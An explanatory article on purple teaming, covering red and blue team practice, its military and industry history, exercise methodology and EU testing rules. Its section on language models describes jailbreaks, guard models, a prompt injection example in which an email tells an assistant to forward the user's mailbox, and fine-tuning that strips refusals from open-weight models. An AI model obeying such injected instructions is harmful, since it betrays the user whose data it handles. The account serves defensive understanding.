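# Purple teaming in cybersecurity and its adaptation to generative AI

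## Penetration tests, red teams, blue teams and open-weight models

Purple teaming is a computer security practice in which a red team, which imitates attackers, and a blue team, which defends the system, work through attacks together. The red team shows the blue team what it did, the blue team adjusts its defences, and the red team repeats the attack to see whether the change worked. The name comes from mixing the two colours. Security staff developed the practice for the network of a single organisation, such as a bank or a ministry. In December 2023, Meta borrowed the name for Purple Llama, a set of open tests and filters for generative AI (software that writes text or makes images on request).

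### Penetration tests and red team engagements

A penetration test is an authorised attack that looks for ways into a system. *CHECK penetration testing*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares it to a health check that finds high blood pressure before it does any harm. The testers use a real attacker's tools and techniques, but they often start with far more information. Under one definition in *penetration testing*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), they receive all available documentation, including source code and manuals, and work under set constraints. Most tests look for weaknesses that combine. For example, a web page that reveals which usernames exist and a login form that allows unlimited password guesses are each small flaws, but together they may let a stranger into an account. The system's owner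 receives a list of flaws to repair.

That list gives the owner little idea whether anyone would have noticed a real intruder. To find out, an organisation commissions a red team engagement. The red team imitates a particular adversary and pursues a goal that adversary would have, such as stealing customer data, without warning the defenders. The European Central Bank (ECB) has written detailed rules for such engagements at banks and other financial firms. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) distinguishes them from penetration tests, which assess technical and configuration flaws, often in a single system, and do not assess a targeted attack on a whole organisation, including its people and processes. Under the European rules, an intelligence provider first works out who might plausibly attack the firm and by what methods. The red team then uses those methods on the firm's live systems.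 Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test, and the blue team faces it "without their foreknowledge", as the ECB's *What is TIBER-EU?* puts it. The test is not pass or fail, and it costs enough that one every three years is the norm.

NIST's *Covert Testing* defines covert red-team work as testing without the knowledge of the IT staff but with the full knowledge and permission of upper management, without which the red team would be breaking in.

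In *First principles*, Howard (2020), who once commanded the US Army's computer emergency response team, holds that a red team may use only the recorded techniques and tools of the adversary it imitates. A red team playing the hacking group Cobalt Spider would be limited to the group's 31 recorded attack techniques and five software tools, while a penetration tester may follow any opening that turns up. Practice is less strict, and the terms are also used loosely. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, for example, uses the term "threat-led penetration test" for what the central bank treats as a red team test. Whether the defenders know about a test in advance is a better guide to the kind of test it is than its label.

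In 2023 CISA, the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, sent a red team against a large federal agency without notice, imitating the hackers of a hostile state. The team got in through a web server that lacked the patch for a known vulnerability, and separately through a phishing message that tricked an employee into running the team's software. On a shared drive it found a file of unencrypted passwords left by a former employee. The file gave it access to several accounts, two of which had kept the same passwords for more than eight years. The team used these accounts to take over the agency's entire Windows network and enter an outside partner's network. The defenders noticed none of this, even when a bug in one of the team's tools sent out 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in one afternoon. A penetration test could have found the missing patch and the password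 file, but it took an unannounced attack to show that nobody was monitoring the traffic.

### What the blue team does

NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* defines the blue team as the group that defends an organisation's information systems against mock attackers, usually over a significant period and under rules that a neutral "white team" referees. The entry also applies the term to specialists who review a customer's network and recommend repairs, often before a red team arrives. Purple teaming uses the term in the first sense, and in most organisations the defenders are the ordinary security staff.

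Their work starts from logs, the records computers keep of events such as who logged in, which program started and what connected to what. Logs and similar signals make up an organisation's telemetry, and a defender can see only what the telemetry covers. *To SOC or not to SOC*, by David S, a security architect at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the usual arrangement. A security operations centre feeds the logs into a central tool, which compares entries from different sources, checks them against rules and raises alerts. A rule might raise an alert when one account logs in from two continents within an hour. An analyst then decides whether someone has stolen the account or an employee has an unusual network connection.

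Most of what the logs record is harmless. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the US government's guide to incident response, defines an event as any observable occurrence on a computer system, including a routine software update. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently endangers information or the system holding it, or that breaks security rules or the law. Defenders often need further analysis to decide whether an event is an incident. If they decide it is, they respond by containing the intruder and removing whatever the intruder installed, and then recover by restoring the damaged systems. Years ago this usually took a day or two, but according to Nelson and colleagues it now takes weeks or months in many cases.

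The chain can break at any link, and CISA found several broken in the agency it attacked in 2023. The agency collected and kept its logs poorly, and bureaucratic procedures and scattered teams slowed down the people who might have acted. Its detection rules matched known signs of an attack, such as the names or digital fingerprints of files from earlier attacks, so the red team evaded them by not reusing such files. The next phase was much closer to purple teaming than the covert phase had been. The red team spent three months with the defenders, showing them how its methods had evaded the rules and proposing new ones that detect suspicious behaviour regardless of the tool used.

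Logging can stop without anyone noticing. David S recommends planting a harmless marker in a service and raising an alert if the marker does not appear in the logs within a set time. Purple teams apply the same idea to whole attacks, doing something known and checking that the defender can see it.

### The military origin and Eligible Receiver 97

The colours come from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice to the Prussian army of the early nineteenth century. Howard repeats a second-hand story that Prussian officers played a tabletop game with blue pieces for their own side, because their soldiers wore blue, and red pieces for the enemy. The Cold War history is easier to confirm. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*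 (2024) says the US military formally used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s. Authorised attacks on computers began in the same period. In 1971 the US Air Force hired the consultant James Anderson to study how outsiders could penetrate its shared machines, and Howard considers the method in Anderson's 1972 report to still be the basis of penetration testing.

Eligible Receiver 97, a US military exercise in June 1997, pitted a red team against a blue team on national networks. Martelle's *Eligible Receiver 97* (2018) reconstructs it from declassified documents and an earlier history by the journalist Fred Kaplan. The red team came from the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, and played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to pressure the US government into changing its policies. In the scenario, it first attacked civilian infrastructure, especially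 the power grids and emergency telephone lines of eight American cities, then the telephones, fax machines and computers of US Pacific Command and the Pentagon. A further phase, not publicly known until 2018, added mock physical attacks, including role-players hijacking a ship at sea. A blue team from several agencies had to advise the people running the defence.

The red team used off-the-shelf equipment and tools commonly available on the internet. It showed that it could compromise the civilian networks, and it penetrated the military ones deeply enough to degrade command and control. Keith Abernethy, who chose the red team's targets, said that the blue team was "on the run by the third day" and that the attackers had used only about 30% of what they could have. Abernethy was on the winning side, but the memos of a Marine general who observed the exercise support his account. The defenders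 had trouble telling crime from a directed attack, so they could not decide whether the military or the police should respond.

In December 1998 the Department of Defense set up its first joint command for defending its networks, which grew through several reorganisations into today's US Cyber Command. The exercise also sped up plans for a scale of alert levels for computer networks. Martelle links these changes directly to the exercise, though a real intrusion some months after it, which investigators named Solar Sunrise, also added to the pressure for them. The changes concerned who was in charge and how alert they should be. Purple teaming later added the practice of repeating an attack on the same network to check whether a particular repair had held.

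### Language models and the attacks on them

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text should come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training on an enormous body of text. Because nobody writes the model's answers into it line by line, an engineer cannot fix a bad one by installing a patch for a known fault, as the agency's staff could with their web server.

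Most developers add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. They train it on examples of such requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing. This adjusts the weights so that refusal becomes very likely, but not certain. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway, usually by disguising or reframing the request so that it no longer resembles the training examples.

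Safety training sometimes fails, so many products add a guard model, a separate classifier that checks the language model's inputs or outputs against a list of forbidden content. It does roughly the same job as a blue team's detection rules and, like them, misses some attacks and wrongly flags some harmless requests or answers (false positives). Testers commonly measure the misses by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. A low rate means little unless testers also report false positives, because a filter that blocks everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

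In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while doing a job for somebody else. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the day's email, which includes a stranger's message with an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address. The model receives the request and the email as one stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the stranger's. The user is normally the victim of a prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker. The damage depends on what the surrounding software allows the model to do. A model that can send email may forward the mailbox to the attacker, while one that can only write summaries will produce a bad summary.

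People who look for such failures on purpose also call their work red teaming. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) traces the term from the military to cybersecurity and then to AI, where its meaning is still unclear. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) compares 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on cybersecurity red teams and shows how little the two fields overlap. Every AI paper reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the cybersecurity papers did. The AI papers also left out stages that a security tester would take for granted, such as agreeing the terms beforehand and scanning the system for weak points. Papers are an imperfect record of what teams do, but the gap is wide. It matters particularly for prompt injection, because the model and the mail software around it both affect how far an attack gets.

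### Hosted and open-weight models

Users reach a hosted model only through an internet service, which runs the model on the operator's computers. The operator can log exchanges, put a guard model in front of the model, close abusive accounts or replace it quickly. This is close to the control a blue team has over its own network.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights as files. Anyone with suitable hardware can download them, run the model with no connection to the developer, leave out the guard model and train the model further. Further training on a modest set of examples can teach the model a new skill, and it can also weaken or remove the model's refusals. Someone other than the developer often publishes the modified copy, called a derivative model, under a new name. The developer can release a better version later but cannot recall existing copies.

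Open weights also split the work of defence between the developer, which trains and releases the model, and the deployer, which runs it in a product or service. A company that sells access to its own chatbot is both. A clinic that builds an appointment assistant on downloaded weights is only a deployer, and the developer may not know it exists. The clinic holds the logs, chooses the filters and decides whether to install updates. Someone who downloads the same weights to misuse them has no reason to keep logs or filters.

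The red team of 2023 worked on a network with one owner. The agency could share its logs with the attackers, its staff could change the detection rules, and the red team could then test the improvements on the same machines. For an open-weight model, any logs are scattered among deployers, and a fix reaches only the people who choose to install it. Purple teaming was built for one organisation's network, so it is unclear how it would work for a model that anyone may copy.

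## How purple teaming arose and what its practitioners dispute

Purple teaming grew out of a complaint that red teams and penetration testers kept beating defenders, but the defenders did not improve. *Moving the Industry Forward*, a 2014 talk at the American hacker conference Notacon, was a blunt early version of this complaint. The speaker said that testers "blow stuff up, write the report and leave", then come back a year later and do the same again. Meanwhile, the defenders, or blue team, have to protect a whole company, while an intruder needs only one flaw. The speaker wanted organisations to replace covert tests with joint ones and to build defences against every stage of an attack.

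Some red teamers agreed. Chris Gates served on a US Army red team and later worked as a security consultant before joining Facebook. In the comments under *More on Purple Teaming* (2016), a post on his Carnal0wnage blog, he admitted that his reports had very rarely covered detection and that he had even more rarely known whether the client had caught him along the way. A reader replied that government red teams repeatedly refused to explain how they had got in, and that taking the question to senior executives and generals had made no difference.

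Pride explains some of this secrecy, but red teams also had a practical reason for it. Their tools leave recognisable traces, such as a particular pattern of network traffic. Once a red team shows the defenders those traces, the defenders can write a rule that catches the tool every time, and the red team needs a new tool. Raphael Mudge, who developed the attack software Cobalt Strike, described the problem on its blog in 2014 and offered a feature of his own product as a remedy. The feature let users change what the tool's traffic looked like, so a red team could reveal one set of traces and return with another.

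### Hacking to get caught

In 2014 several people proposed that red and blue teams work together, and it is unclear who first called this purple. BSidesNashville's *Seeing Purple* (2014) modeled a combined red and blue team inside a company on military war games. That May, the consultancy Secure Ideas held a webcast that Tackett (2014), in *Comprehensive Testing*, described as being about "Purple Teaming". The same month, Mudge gave a talk at the ShowMeCon conference titled *Hacking to Get Caught*, which is the opposite of a red team's usual aim.

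Mudge's post later that year describes an exercise that assumes the attacker is already inside the network, because repairing the flaw that first let a spy in will not stop them if they have been reading the company's files for three years. The attacking team follows a script, which it can base on a real intrusion, and imitates a particular adversary closely enough for the defenders to find the traces that adversary would leave. The team tells the defenders what it did, either during the attack or afterwards. It then needs to be able to repeat the scenario with some details changed, to measure whether the defenders have improved.

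A full red team engagement is long and expensive. Mudge thought an organisation could instead spend one day a quarter on exercises like these, on its own network and with the monitoring tools its staff used every day. Military-style cyber exercises usually take place in a laboratory, where many of those tools are missing and the defenders expect an attack.

Mudge preferred to call this "adversary simulation" and used "purple teaming" for the wider discussion about how red and blue teams might cooperate. To show the difference, he described three ways to demonstrate how an intruder moves from one computer to the next. A penetration tester might use a standard hacking tool, and a red team member might use programs already built into Windows. Someone simulating a particular government's hackers would copy the method investigators had seen those hackers use, even if an easier one was available.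 All three could then explain to the defenders what they had done, but only the simulation would prepare the defenders for that government's hackers.

### Facebook's exercises

Gates moved to Facebook to work on attacks from the inside and described the experience at Ruxcon, an Australian security conference. His written account covers about 18 months of what he called "going purple". He meant it for a Facebook page, but it never appeared there. In January 2016, after changing jobs, he posted it on his own blog, Carnal0wnage, replacing the company's name with "$previousjob". His personal site's summary of the talk names Facebook.

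Facebook first changed its reporting lines, putting its red team inside the incident response team so that attackers and defenders answered to the same managers. Many companies ran red and blue teams as separate departments, and Gates thought this created animosity, with each side so focused on beating the other that neither got better at protecting the company. Facebook also wanted its own employees as attackers, because outsiders did not know such a complicated company well enough to devise interesting attacks.

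The second change was to the purpose of an exercise. Facebook's red team spent less effort on finding new vulnerabilities and more on training the defenders and exposing broken tools and procedures. The most important part was what the attacker did after breaking in, such as moving between machines and securing a way back. To reach that part quickly, a trusted employee could let the attackers in, for instance by deliberately opening a phishing message. If the break-in set off an alert, the incident response manager could suppress it so that the attack continued.

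An exercise that starts this way is not a fair test of the company's outer defences, because it cannot show whether the phishing message would have fooled anyone or whether the first alert would have ended a real attack within the hour. But an exercise that ends at the first alert gives the defenders no practice against an intruder who gets past it. According to Cobalt Strike's *2015's Red Team Tradecraft*, many internal red teams were also starting from access that somebody had given them, because they had days or weeks to do what might take a real attacker months.

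Facebook also had both teams contribute to the exercise report, whereas a red team's report normally described the attack and left out the defenders' response. Between exercises, the red team worked out things the company had previously only assumed, such as how far an intruder could get with a certain set of passwords. Its members had to keep up with new attack tools anyway, and they used that knowledge to write rules for detecting them. Gates's post gives no figures for how much Facebook's detection improved, and he had worked on the programme himself.

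Meta, which was called Facebook until 2021, practised purple teaming on its own network years before it released Purple Llama in 2023. No known source links that work to Purple Llama. Gates had left the company by January 2016, and by 2023 the term was common enough that Meta's AI staff could have learned it elsewhere.

In March 2016 Gates remarked that purple teaming already had as many definitions as there were talks on it. He defined it as an exercise, ranging from a penetration test to a full red team engagement, built around "clear training objectives" for the defenders. He said the attackers also need a plan to be caught. If the defenders miss them, the attackers deliberately trigger an alert so that the defenders can still practise their response.

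His main example was PsExec, a Microsoft tool that administrators and intruders alike use to run programs on other Windows computers across a network. After the blue team writes alerts for PsExec, the red team uses it at some point to test whether the alerts work and whether the blue team can tell which computers the attackers reached. The red team then switches to other programs that do the same job, such as winexe or the version in the Metasploit hacking toolkit, and the blue team refines its alerts each time. An alert that recognises only Microsoft's own file will fail at the first switch. The federal agency that CISA attacked in 2023 had this weakness throughout its detection rules.

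The blue team's manager can also steer the exercise towards a known weak spot. For example, a manager who trusts the company's monitoring of Windows but not of Macs and Linux machines could tell the red team to avoid Windows.

### Whether it is only red teaming done properly

An anonymous reader replied to Gates's definition with "This is all Red Team" and said the idea came from the army. A later commenter, apparently the same person, wrote that in an army combat unit "red" had meant the adversary and "blue" the defence, and that every exercise trained both, whatever its goals. The commenter said at least three consultancies already worked this way, and agreed with everything Gates recommended except the name.

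Gates replied by drawing on his years in the army, where his red team had taken no interest in teaching anyone how to catch it. The same organisation had a blue team that taught people to manage vulnerabilities, but the two teams coordinated only at a high level. He wrote that he had read the manuals too, and that they did not describe what he had seen. Another veteran of the same army team, who had since moved to the defending side, had little patience for arguments over terms but agreed with Gates that a red team exists to make the blue team better and does this by working with it.

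A reader called dre raised the stricter objection that only outsiders can be a red team, and that an organisation that attacks itself with real traffic and real alerts is running an adversary simulation. By these definitions, "purple teaming" could refer only to a discussion around a table without computers. Gates suspected that dre was joking. Few practitioners seem to have adopted this usage, and it would exclude nearly everything that people now sell or practise as purple teaming.

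Later American government practice supports the anonymous reader. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a red team assessment of about three months at an organisation that runs critical infrastructure. The red team first tries to stay hidden, then tries to provoke a response from the organisation's staff and systems, much like Gates's plan to be caught. The 2023 assessment of the federal agency also ended in joint work, and CISA calls the whole exercise a red team assessment. A red team can therefore work with defenders without changing its name. Gates's claim was that the red teams he knew did not do so, and the two CISA assessments don't contradict him, since they took place years later. The same doubt applies to AI red teaming, because an outsider cannot tell from the name alone whether anyone repairs what the testers find.

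The distinction still matters because joint work cannot show whether anyone would have noticed an unannounced attack. Security staff disagree about whether to start with joint exercises or unannounced attacks. In *Building an Internal Red Team?*, Orchilles reports that the internal red teams he and a colleague had built all started with stealthy attacks and soon moved to purple teaming. He advises new programmes to begin with a purple team exercise, which gets people cooperating early. Orchilles was an executive at SCYTHE, which sells software for such exercises.

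### A team or a way of working

The security writer Daniel Miessler thinks the word "team" is misleading because it suggests a group with a manager and a budget. He sees purple as a function, the sharing of information between red and blue teams, and argues that an organisation whose two teams work properly should not need a third. He considers a red team that will not share its methods a bad red team. He compares companies that set up a purple team to a restaurant whose waiters refuse to carry food to the tables and whose owner responds by hiring "kitchen-to-table coordinators". Outside help may be useful for a while, in his view, but the two teams should not depend on it to communicate.

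SCYTHE took the opposite view in 2021. Its *Introducing the Purple Team Maturity Model* observes that people mostly used "purple team" as a verb, for an exercise that ends after a day or six weeks, and urges them to use it as a noun, for a permanent team with mixed skills and common goals. The model grades such a team on how well it understands attacks and how well it understands detection. At the lowest level the team runs tools made by others, at the next it connects them to its own systems, and at the highest it creates new ones. A team that writes excellent detection rules but knows little about attacks might start with ready-made attack plans and later hire someone to write new ones.

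Miessler explicitly rejects a group that fills both roles, so the disagreement is real. But SCYTHE has not consistently called for permanent teams. Its *Purple Team Exercise Framework v2* (2021) describes a "virtual team" of red, blue and threat intelligence staff who study each new attack method as it appears. The current version has a new five-level maturity model, ranging from improvised exercises to a continuous programme, and no level calls for a permanent team.

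Organisations have tried most of the possible arrangements. The veteran who backed Gates had formed a purple team from members of both sides. Every week he taught the defenders an attack, which they ran on their own live network and then looked for in their data. If they found no trace of it, they wrote a new detection rule. At the security conference SANS Hackfest (2024), the security chief of the financial company Brex described building a first "purple" team in 2016 and later, at Brex, making purple part of how the company operated. Bakshi (2021), in the auditors' column *Help Source Q&A*, records a largely unrelated use of the term, for ordinary employees who know about likely threats and try to spot the red team before the blue team has to.

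Neither Miessler nor SCYTHE compares organisations that chose differently, so the case for each rests on argument. A permanent team is more likely to keep the work going when everyone is busy. But people who write both the attack and the rule against it will tend to test what they have already thought of. Facebook's arrangement, with separate jobs under shared management, reduces that risk and still gives the two sides a reason to talk. Its own danger is that a red team brought inside a company can end up restricted and demoralised, which Miessler lists among the signs of trouble.

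### Purple teaming as a product

Miessler also writes of the companies selling purple team engagements that "90% of this hype is marketing and sales". The figure is rhetorical, but plenty of evidence supports his suspicion. Secure Ideas now advertises purple team engagements beneath its 2014 webcast. Before the 2015 Black Hat conference, Mudge predicted on the Cobalt Strike blog that adversary simulation would come to make up most of the penetration testing market, in which he sold a tool. SCYTHE explains at each of the three levels of its 2021 model how its own product helps a customer reach that level.

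TrustedSec, a security firm that sells purple teaming, acknowledges in *Detection Alchemy* that some people know the term only as a buzzword and that the content varies from one company to the next. It also insists that its own version is "NOT a red team exercise". Its consultants attack the client's systems, find the traces in the client's logs and write detection rules with the client's staff, repeating the process several times. They recommend that clients first have a central tool for their logs and complete a few penetration tests, which rules out some potential customers. Miessler credits Dave Kennedy, TrustedSec's founder, with helping to shape the argument that separate purple teams should be unnecessary. Selling a few weeks of joint work is consistent with that argument, as long as the client's own teams keep working together afterwards.

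*Red, Blue and Purple Teams* (Dale, 2019), a paper paid for by the security vendor Core Security, describes a blue team that shared its screen with the red team. Within ten minutes they found that a suspected vulnerability was a false alarm, which would otherwise have taken hours to establish. The defenders had also noticed their payment platform crashing and did not know whether the red team was responsible. The two teams went through the logs together and found a flaw that could have caused damage for years, which the organisation then repaired. This is one success story chosen by an advocate, but the benefit came from the two teams talking and required no special product.

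Even at Facebook, where the red team had no customers, the exercises served partly as advertising. Gates counted among the benefits of the joint reports that they showed senior managers the value of the incident response team and the equipment it had bought. A more useful question for a buyer is who does the work. SCYTHE gives its framework away and says that no paid tools are necessary, but it also sells a managed service in which its own staff can run both sides of an exercise. If the client's defenders only receive the report, they are in the same situation that prompted the 2014 complaint.

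## How a purple team exercise runs and what has been measured

The 2021 edition of SCYTHE's Purple Team Exercise Framework breaks the loop of attack, repair and retest into steps, starting well before the first attack. SCYTHE's *Purple Team Exercise Framework V4* introduces the current edition, which has more on cloud services and covers attacks on AI systems.

### Choosing an adversary and extracting its procedures

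The loop begins with threat intelligence, evidence about who attacks similar organisations and how. Analysts examine the organisation from outside, as an intruder would, and interview its staff. They then choose an adversary to imitate, considering whether it has the motive, skill, money and opportunity to attack the organisation. This step produces a named adversary and a collection of reports on its past intrusions. SCYTHE advises newcomers to start with a less sophisticated adversary. An organisation that has never worked out who threatens it can borrow a ready-made plan for a well-documented group, but it may then spend a week practising against a group that has no interest in attacking it.

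The analysts next search the reports for procedures. The framework distinguishes between tactics, techniques and procedures, which security staff often group together as "TTPs". A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at some stage, such as obtaining passwords. A technique is a general way of doing it, such as copying passwords out of a computer's memory. A procedure is the exact series of steps, down to the program and the options typed after its name. The red team needs procedures because two ways of carrying out the same technique can leave quite different traces.

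Published reports often lack that detail. Most of the field uses ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. *The Procedural Semantics Gap in Structured CTI* (2025) tested whether ATT&CK's public data were enough to imitate an adversary with Caldera, MITRE's software for automated attacks. The data contained a great deal about what attackers had done, but no reusable procedures that a machine could execute. A red team that has only the name of a technique must fill in the rest, often with a generic script from a public library such as Atomic Red Team. The exercise then tests the defences against a script that the adversary may never have used.

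The choice of script matters even more when the organisation bought its defences. Vendors often keep their detection rules secret, so the buyer can judge a product only by how it reacts to a test. SpecterOps (2023), which sells purple team assessments, says that the details matter when choosing a test case to represent each behaviour. If the red team happens to choose the version that every product recognises, the buyer will see a good result but learn almost nothing from it.

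The testers' habits can also hinder an exercise. *Purple Team Part 2*, the security company mnemonic's account of its first year selling these exercises, reports that testers with a background in penetration testing kept using their usual tools and had a limited grasp of how real attackers work. To correct this, the company brought in its threat intelligence staff, who supplied details from real intrusions, including some the company had helped investigate.

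### Predicting the result, attacking and searching

Before each attack procedure, the defenders say what they expect to see. The security operations centre says whether the procedure should produce logs or an alert. The hunt team, which searches the logs for intruders that no alert has caught, says whether its searches would find the procedure. Forensic investigators say whether they have a documented way to establish that it happened. The coordinator records the answers in a table with one row per procedure, showing the expected traces and the team that should see them.

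A wrong prediction is a finding, because it shows that the organisation thought it had protection it lacked. But the prediction has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. If an analyst says only that "something would probably show up", almost any result will seem to confirm it.

Meanwhile, the red team rehearses its commands on spare machines configured like the targets. The targets should be live systems or new machines built from the organisation's standard installation, with the usual security software reporting to the usual screens. SCYTHE recommends at least two targets for each of Windows, Linux and macOS. The red team then runs the procedure while sharing its screen, and tells everyone the address it is attacking from, the target and the exact time.

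This gives the defenders a known event to look for, provided that the attack worked. If the command failed without an error message, the defenders can't tell from an empty log whether they would have detected the attack. Inaccurate records of the commands cause similar problems. At mnemonic, one tester spent an entire exercise noting every command by hand in a spreadsheet. The company moved to VECTR, a free program for tracking exercises, but testers still had to press a button before each command and sometimes couldn't remember whether they had. The company got accurate times only when it used a script that both ran the commands and logged them.

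The blue team now follows its normal process and shows the others any alert or log entry it finds. The coordinator records the result and tracks the time, and may have to end a slow investigation before the blue team finds an answer. Because the blue team already knows when and where to look, finding the attack shows only that evidence of it exists.

### Adjusting the defence and repeating the attack

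If the blue team missed the procedure, the staff who write detection rules look for a change they can make on the spot, such as turning on a log or loosening a rule. The red team then runs the procedure again. Slower repairs go on a list, each with an owner and an estimated date. The coordinator's report usually follows within two weeks.

Many of the problems that exercises find are never fixed. SCYTHE complains on its website that most exercises produce "findings, not outcomes", because teams write a report and file it away. To prevent this, the fourth edition of its framework sorts failures into five types, so that it is clear who should fix each one. For example, the people who run the servers might be responsible for a missing log, and the manager of the operations centre for a confusing instruction.

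The first retest should use exactly the same procedure as the original test. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) argues that an attack plan can measure the defences only if the testers write it beforehand and run it identically against each version of them. If the red team changes its command when the blue team changes its rule, nobody can tell which change affected the result.

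However, an identical retest shows only that the new rule catches this command. The red team has to vary the procedure in a second retest, as Gates's did with PsExec, to find out whether the rule detects the behaviour. Automated tools have been weak at varying procedures. *Bounty Hunter* (2025) reviewed existing approaches to imitating adversaries and found that they covered too few techniques and varied their behaviour too little. It also released an extension to Caldera meant to improve on them.

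Repairs can also stop working months later, when somebody replaces a server or changes a log format. GitLab, which makes software for programmers, has a programme for this called Atomic Testing, which makes it easy to rerun old attacks. GitLab compares these repeat tests to unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers run whenever they change their code. Its shorter purple team operations take one or two weeks. The two teams choose a relevant technique, usually run it inside a virtual machine, check whether the blue team detects it, and create or improve the detection. The published steps for these operations do not include a retest, so that has to come from Atomic Testing.

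### What the teams count

Installing a patch closes a vulnerability, but according to SCYTHE's framework, a technique is neither open nor closed and a patch will rarely deal with it. This is because intruders use things the organisation needs. For example, administrators and software updates depend on scheduled tasks in Windows, but an intruder can also schedule a task to get back in after a restart. Microsoft cannot remove the feature, and a company that blocked it would break its own machines. Defenders can only make malicious use harder, notice it sooner and respond faster.

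The exercise therefore records how far the defence got with each procedure. The lowest result is no record of the activity. Next comes a log on the attacked machine, which the intruder may be able to delete, and then a log in the central tool, where the blue team can search it. Above that is an alert, which may be triggered only by a known sign of the attack or by the behaviour itself. Secureworks' *Collaborative Adversary Exercise* also distinguishes between a security product detecting the activity and an alert bringing it to the security team's attention, since a product can correctly detect an attack without anyone seeing the detection.

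A plain pass or fail hides these differences. SCYTHE now scores each procedure from 0, for no visibility, to 5, for an automated and well-tuned response. This makes progress visible between exercises, but it treats every one-point step as equal. A company could average 3 by logging and detecting every attack moderately well, or by responding extremely well to half of them and barely seeing the rest.

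The framework also lists the time to detect, to investigate and to remediate, but doesn't define when each starts and ends, so the teams have to agree on that beforehand. Suppose the red team schedules a malicious task at 10:00, an alert appears at 10:04, and an analyst opens it at 10:30. The analyst understands what happened by 10:50 and removes the task at 11:20. The time to detect is 4 minutes if the alert alone counts as detection, or 30 if a person has to notice it. The investigation took 20 minutes, counted from when the analyst opened the alert, and remediation took another 30. All of these times will be shorter in an announced exercise than in a real attack, because the analyst is waiting for the alert.

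### An invented example with 20 procedures

In this example with invented figures, a company runs 20 procedures against its own machines. The central logs contain traces of 14, and 6 of those also raise alerts. The blue team spends a week writing and adjusting rules. The red team then repeats all 20 procedures unchanged, and 13 raise alerts.

| Result | First run | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Logged, with an alert | 6 | 13 |
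| Logged, without an alert | 8 | 1 |
| Not logged | 6 | 6 |

The share of procedures that raise an alert has risen from 30% to 65%. All of the improvement came from the 8 procedures that the company had been logging without using the logs. Of the 14 logged procedures, 13 now raise alerts, so writing more rules for the existing logs can add at most one. The last one might look just like an administrator's daily work, in which case an alert for it would go off all day, and the company may reasonably leave it to the hunt team.

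The central tool has no records of the 6 unlogged procedures, so better rules cannot detect them. The company first has to find out why each record is missing. Suppose 3 of the procedures ran on Linux servers that were not connected to the central tool, 2 left records that stayed on the attacked machines, and the last used a Windows function whose logging was switched off. The company needs to connect the servers, repair the forwarding and turn on the Windows logging. It must then run the 6 procedures again to check that the logs arrive, write rules for them, and run the procedures once more to test the rules. Storing the extra logs costs money, so somebody with a budget has to agree.

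The 65% also leaves out false alarms. If the new rules raise 200 alerts a day about harmless activity, the analysts will soon ignore them, and the company may be worse off. It should try the rules on a few weeks of ordinary logs before declaring success. The 65% also doesn't mean that the company would detect 65% of attackers. A real intrusion uses many procedures, so one good alert near the beginning could be enough, but even 13 alerts would be too late if they arrived after the data had left. The company also chose the 20 procedures itself, and an intruder will use others.

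### The European rules for financial firms

European Union law requires purple teaming only after a covert simulated attack. The Digital Operational Resilience Act obliges important financial firms to undergo red team tests, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out how. The regulation closely follows the ECB's TIBER-EU framework. Countries can choose whether to adopt that framework, but the regulation has applied directly in every member state since July 2025. It covers systemically important banks, clearing houses, securities depositories, the largest trading venues and insurers, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. The authorities can excuse a firm if its risks and importance do not justify a test.

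The firm picks at least three attack scenarios, and the red team spends at least twelve weeks carrying them out on live systems. The European Commission requires secrecy because staff who know about a test are likely to be more alert than usual, which would change the outcome. The few people who know refer to the test by a code name where possible. The secret phase has to come first because secrecy can't be restored once the defenders have heard about the test.

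The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) says a test can sometimes stay secret even after defenders detect the attack. The control team can give the defenders a cover story, such as a local penetration test, or pause the attack until they relax. The red team should then return with a different method, but the ECB warns that testers commonly wait and then reuse the method that was detected.

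Limited purple teaming, in which the red and blue teams cooperate for part of the covert phase, is the last resort. The regulation allows it only in exceptional circumstances that threaten data, property or important services, when the test cannot otherwise continue and the authority has agreed. In the ECB's examples, the blue team is about to shut down a payment system to stop what it takes for a real intruder, has already called the police, or cannot tell the test from a real attack that began during it. The joint period counts towards the twelve weeks, so a firm does not have to start again if its blue team discovers the test near the end.

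"Catch-and-release" is a form of limited purple teaming suited to the last stage of a test, when the blue team keeps catching the red team and blocking its accounts, and a sudden change of method would teach little. The control team tells the defenders that a test is under way and opens a channel between the two sides. When the defenders report something suspicious on one of the agreed machines, the red team says whether it is responsible. If it is, the defenders release the blocked account or machine and the attack continues. They still do not need to know which scenario they are facing. In a war game, a second form, the defenders know what the red team is trying to reach and try to stop it. In a third, the collaborative proof of concept, both teams demonstrate a single weakness that would be too dangerous for the red team to exploit alone, perhaps on a test system with dummy data.

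After the covert phase, the control team tells the blue team what happened. The red team has four weeks to write its report, and the blue team matches its own observations to each step of the attack. Within ten weeks of the attack's end, the two teams must replay what each did. The regulation also requires a purple team exercise on subjects they choose together, and the ECB's guidance applies the same ten-week limit to it. The exercise can cover attacks the red team had no time for or considered too risky.

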